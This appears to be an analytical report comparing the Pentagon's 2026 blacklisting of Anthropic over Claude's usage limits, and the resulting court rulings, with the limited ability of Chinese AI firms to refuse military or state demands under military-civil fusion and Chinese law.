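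Hegseth, the defence secretary, held that no vendor should have a veto over the military. On February 24, 2026, he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply-chain label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on security grounds. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

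Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael later added that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time for any exception to its limits.

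Anthropic answered that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the operation. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer said at a hearing in May that Anthropic might still add "new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a government that distrusts Claude can simply stop buying it.

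The Pentagon's worry is reasonable up to a point. An armed force cannot plan around a tool if the supplier may change the rules, and elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how a country fights. But these are mainly reasons to choose another supplier, and they do not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

### The two court rulings

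Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, protected by the First Amendment.

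Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a contract, saying "we are very close here". Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining specific reason was distrust of the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers.

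The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude under this law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. The majority also held that Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not matter, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would train each of them. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

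The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about motive. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the appeals judges thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The timing doesn't show which motive is right, because Amodei's February 26 statement was both a public criticism and a refusal. Lin's explanation fits the wider penalties better, since a failed negotiation over one contract is little reason to ban a company from the whole government.

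Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

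### What the dispute means for Kania's contrast

Google lost some future revenue and drew some criticism for its refusal in 2018. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures against it, in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. In a brief to the same court, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the measures could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. Kania had counted this kind of debate as an American advantage. In her article, the pressure on American companies comes from employees and activists, and she does not consider that Washington might punish a refusal.

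Kania's contrast between the US and China still holds in part. She found it hard to imagine a campaign like the one at Google happening in China, let alone succeeding. In the US, Anthropic publicly refused its own government, sued it and won one of two cases. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Lawfare identifies this role for courts, companies and others outside the state as a key difference between the two countries' AI policy debates.

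American companies now depend more on the courts for this freedom than Google did in 2018. Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If the appeals ruling stands, American companies can still limit military use of their AI, but the Pentagon can treat those limits as a security risk.

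## Can Chinese AI companies refuse to work for the state?

Chinese AI companies can usually stay out of military work, but they probably could not refuse a direct demand from the Communist Party's leaders. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of the country's private high-technology firms did any defence work. Some large firms have also stalled when regulators asked for data. It is much harder to imagine a Chinese company publicly defying its government and suing it, as Anthropic did in 2026.

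### What Kania claimed in 2018

Kania's Foreign Policy article describes the party's growing hold over technology companies. Xi had revived the Mao-era idea that the party "leads everything". Most major technology companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, had a party secretary to represent the party's interests. The party had also drawn executives into its network, for instance through seats in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body.

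In spring 2018 the chief executive of Sogou, a search and speech-recognition company, predicted that companies and the state would be "fused together". He said the state might ask a company to set up a party committee or to sell the state a stake. Firms that agreed could receive "massive support", while those that went their own way would find things "more painful than in the past". He was describing rewards and penalties rather than orders that companies could not disobey. Censors later removed his remarks.

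The facial-recognition companies Yitu and SenseTime already supported policing directly, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek had helped develop surveillance in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Police forces are good customers, so these cases do not show that the state had to force the companies to do this work.

Kania's main military example was Baidu. In January 2018, it set up a laboratory with the 28th Research Institute of CETC, the state-owned defence group, to bring big data, AI and cloud computing into military command systems. The institute, also known as the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, is an established military supplier. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* that the institute won five AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024, including one worth $5.1 million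 for a big-data information system. Their descriptions of these contracts don't mention Baidu.

In her Hoover Institution essay, Kania wrote that China was using incentives and partnerships to bring companies and universities into military work. She thought the success of military-civil fusion would depend on mobilising the leading ones. This fits badly with the title of the Foreign Policy article, because if companies couldn't say no, there would be little doubt that China could mobilise them.

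### Party committees and state money

A party committee gives the party information about a company and a voice inside it, often before anyone needs to issue an order. How much a committee can change is less clear. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for CNAS, Kania and Lorand Laskai cite research showing that even state-owned companies do not always follow the party's orders, and often comply only symbolically when they do. Among private companies, compliance depended most on whether the chief executive or board had political connections. The seats that the party offers executives may therefore matter more than the committees.

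The state can also buy a stake in a company or offer cheaper finance to firms that serve the party's goals. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 investment funds set up since 2015 for firms involved in military-civil fusion, with a planned total of $68.5 billion. The sum invested was probably much smaller, because some funds appeared to spend less than they raised or to exaggerate what they had raised. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), her testimony to a congressional commission, Kania estimated that several billion dollars had been dedicated to such funds between about 2016 and 2020.

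### What the law requires

Mike Pence, as vice-president, and Mike Pompeo, as secretary of state, claimed that Chinese law requires companies to share their technology with the Chinese military. Thiel claimed that a constitutional amendment required researchers in China to share all their work with the PLA.

Kania and Laskai found no such requirement. Thiel appears to have mistaken the Communist Party's constitution for the country's. In October 2017 the party listed military-civil fusion in its constitution as one of seven strategies for members to carry out. That constitution binds only party members, and the passage contains no requirements for companies.

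The National Intelligence Law of 2017 comes closer to what the officials described. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. People who obstruct intelligence work risk up to 15 days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. Article 8 tells the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, but a Chinese company has no independent court where it could enforce this.

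The law does not define "intelligence work", and much depends on how broadly the term is read. It would easily cover a request for a customer's messages, but much less clearly an order to build target-recognition software for the navy, which is weapons development. Kania and Laskai group the law with national security and cybersecurity laws that impose similarly vague duties. They accept that officials could stretch these duties to cover defence technology, but conclude that none of the laws creates a system for compelling companies to take part or hand over inventions.

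Under the National Defense Law of 1997, anyone who refused to perform defence obligations could face legal consequences, yet most private companies stayed out of military work for the next two decades. China's legislature has also considered a separate law on military-civil fusion since 2012, though Kania thought in 2023 that the effort had stalled. The interest in a new law suggests that existing law may not be enough to compel companies, although governments also pass laws to organise powers they already have.

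Kania and Laskai think the Chinese state can take a technology it badly wants even without specific legal authority, because the company has little hope of help from the courts or the press. They doubt that this happens routinely or would work well as a policy. Officials can seize a particular invention, but a complex weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and threats are a poor way to make all those companies innovate together.

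Companies have also found ways to resist. When China's internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then supplied it on paper, which made the data harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring programme. But these requests came from civilian agencies, and resistance has since become riskier. In 2021 the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, and in 2022 it fined the company about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws.

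*Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, an early 2021 reply available on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more pessimistic. It cites a Reuters report that BGI, the world's largest genomics company, was working with the Chinese military, and quotes a former CIA official who said that Tencent helps China's security services whenever they need it. Kania and Laskai could accept both claims. BGI may have wanted the work, and the official was talking about security services, whose requests the National Intelligence Law covers directly. A remark by one unnamed former official is also weak evidence of how often such requests occur.

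### How Kania's view changed

By 2019 Kania was emphasising how little some leading firms seemed to do for the PLA. In an essay for The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, she wrote that they appeared less involved in defence than one might expect in comparison with American companies. They faced fierce commercial competition, and those with ambitions abroad, such as Alibaba, tended to be less open about any military ties. She still thought a Chinese company was unlikely to be willing or able to resist the state as an American one can. But she thought the state had reason to hold back, because compelling companies too readily could do wider damage, for instance by discouraging entrepreneurs from developing inventions they expect to lose.

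She also described a lot of waste in the military-civil fusion programme. Some companies might adopt the label mainly to get state money, and the new investment funds could worsen corruption in the defence industry. Local governments applied the label so widely that the programme was hard to coordinate.

The 2021 report with Laskai gave the 2% estimate for 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010, and said that most of these firms had only supporting roles. The state's rules kept many of the other companies out of military work, so they had never refused it. Licensing was burdensome, and companies with foreign investors could not get the licences they needed. Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company, left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty. Baidu and Alibaba have many foreign shareholders, so these rules may have limited their military work more than any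 reluctance did.

These barriers were already falling. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Weinstein (2021), then at CSET, cited Chinese data showing that the number of private firms qualified as defence contractors rose from over 500 in 2013 to more than 2,300 by 2019. In 2017 the PLA merged two of the four licences a firm might need, which shortened the process by about six months. A firm still had to meet secrecy requirements for three years before applying for the other licences. Weinstein argued that analysts should watch for signs of progress and not dwell on how far the strategy was from completion.

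Kania had moved some way towards this view by 2023. She warned of "technological surprise", thought that military-civil fusion would probably exceed comparable American programmes in scale, and believed that more firms were taking part than in 2019. She also pointed out that a few very capable suppliers can matter more than many ordinary ones. She still considered coercion "certainly feasible" but unlikely to be "a systemic or scalable solution". She had become more worried about what China could achieve by paying companies and making it easier for them to work with the military.

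### Who sells AI to the PLA

Published contracts are better evidence of how many firms take part than expert estimates are. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keyword searches and language models to find and sort the notices, and checked a sample of the extracted data by hand. They then researched the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and classed 243 as "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were less than 15 years old.

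The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. But their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies, and they received only about a quarter of the disclosed money that went to the 338 organisations. CETC won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company.

iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor. One was for speech translation and another was for a decision aid. iFlytek reportedly gave up its shares in the company in 2021, but iFlytek executives were the ultimate owners afterwards. Baidu and Alibaba were therefore not among the PLA's top AI suppliers under their own names, at least in published contracts.

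The Chinese government has little need to force companies to do this work, because thousands of organisations bid for it. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 that bid for at least one contract, of which 1,560 won one. A small public contract can lead to unpublished ones with better profit margins, and military suppliers can also gain subsidies and prestige. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA describes sensitive capabilities so explicitly in its public requests because it wants to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry.

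However, contract data cannot show how often companies refuse, because there would be no public notice if a company turned down a private request or gave in to one. McFaul and colleagues also cannot tell whether military-civil fusion policies brought these companies in, and they expect that many nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state.

### The American blacklist

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counted 65 additions, 17 of them parent companies and 48 subsidiaries. Caixin's *Pentagon Blacklists Alibaba, Baidu and BYD Over Alleged Military Ties* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had already listed Alibaba and Baidu in February. The Pentagon withdrew that version without explanation before President Trump's visit to China,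 according to investingLive's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to China military-linked firms list* (2026).

Since June 30 the Pentagon has generally been barred from contracting directly with listed companies, and restrictions on buying their products through other suppliers begin in June 2027. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), expected the ban on direct contracts to have little immediate effect. The 2027 restrictions could matter more, because American defence suppliers might have to drop listed Chinese firms.

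The Pentagon's list is weak evidence that Chinese companies cannot refuse military work. Under the law, the Pentagon must identify companies with direct or indirect ties to the PLA, as The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* explains. The law's definition also covers some companies that receive state help through military-civil fusion zones, so a company could qualify without selling a weapon or receiving an order. The February withdrawal suggests that diplomacy may also affect when the Pentagon lists a company.

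Baidu has at least one documented military link, the CETC laboratory. In November 2025, Alibaba rejected a White House accusation that it was helping the Chinese military. Such a denial is hard for outsiders to assess, because a company that had helped Chinese intelligence would be legally required to keep it secret.

### Where refusal is hardest

Companies have much less choice about censorship than about military contracts. Wang (2026) writes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the party's information controls are built into Chinese AI models, and that other countries import those controls when they adopt the models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A company that decides not to bid for a PLA contract can still sell its chatbot in China, but one that ignores these rules cannot.

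The party has also taken an interest in newer developers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at low cost. China's leaders, apparently surprised by their developers' success, invited leading AI pioneers to high-level party meetings and promised new AI laws, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Such invitations are hard to decline, and they create the kind of political connection that Kania and Laskai associate with compliance. They do not show that these developers have accepted military orders. Any disagreements might never become public, since Lawfare reports that the leaders of Chinese AI companies avoid advising Beijing on how to handle AI's effects on society.

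Companies would probably have the least choice in a war. In her 2023 testimony, Kania described local alliances that prepare high-technology companies for national defence mobilisation, and plans for militias to recruit AI technicians. Shanghai set up a militia unit with drones as early as 2015. A 2010 Chinese law lets the state requisition civilian property when it mobilises for war. The United States has comparable powers under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. But an American company can ask an independent judge to block such an order.
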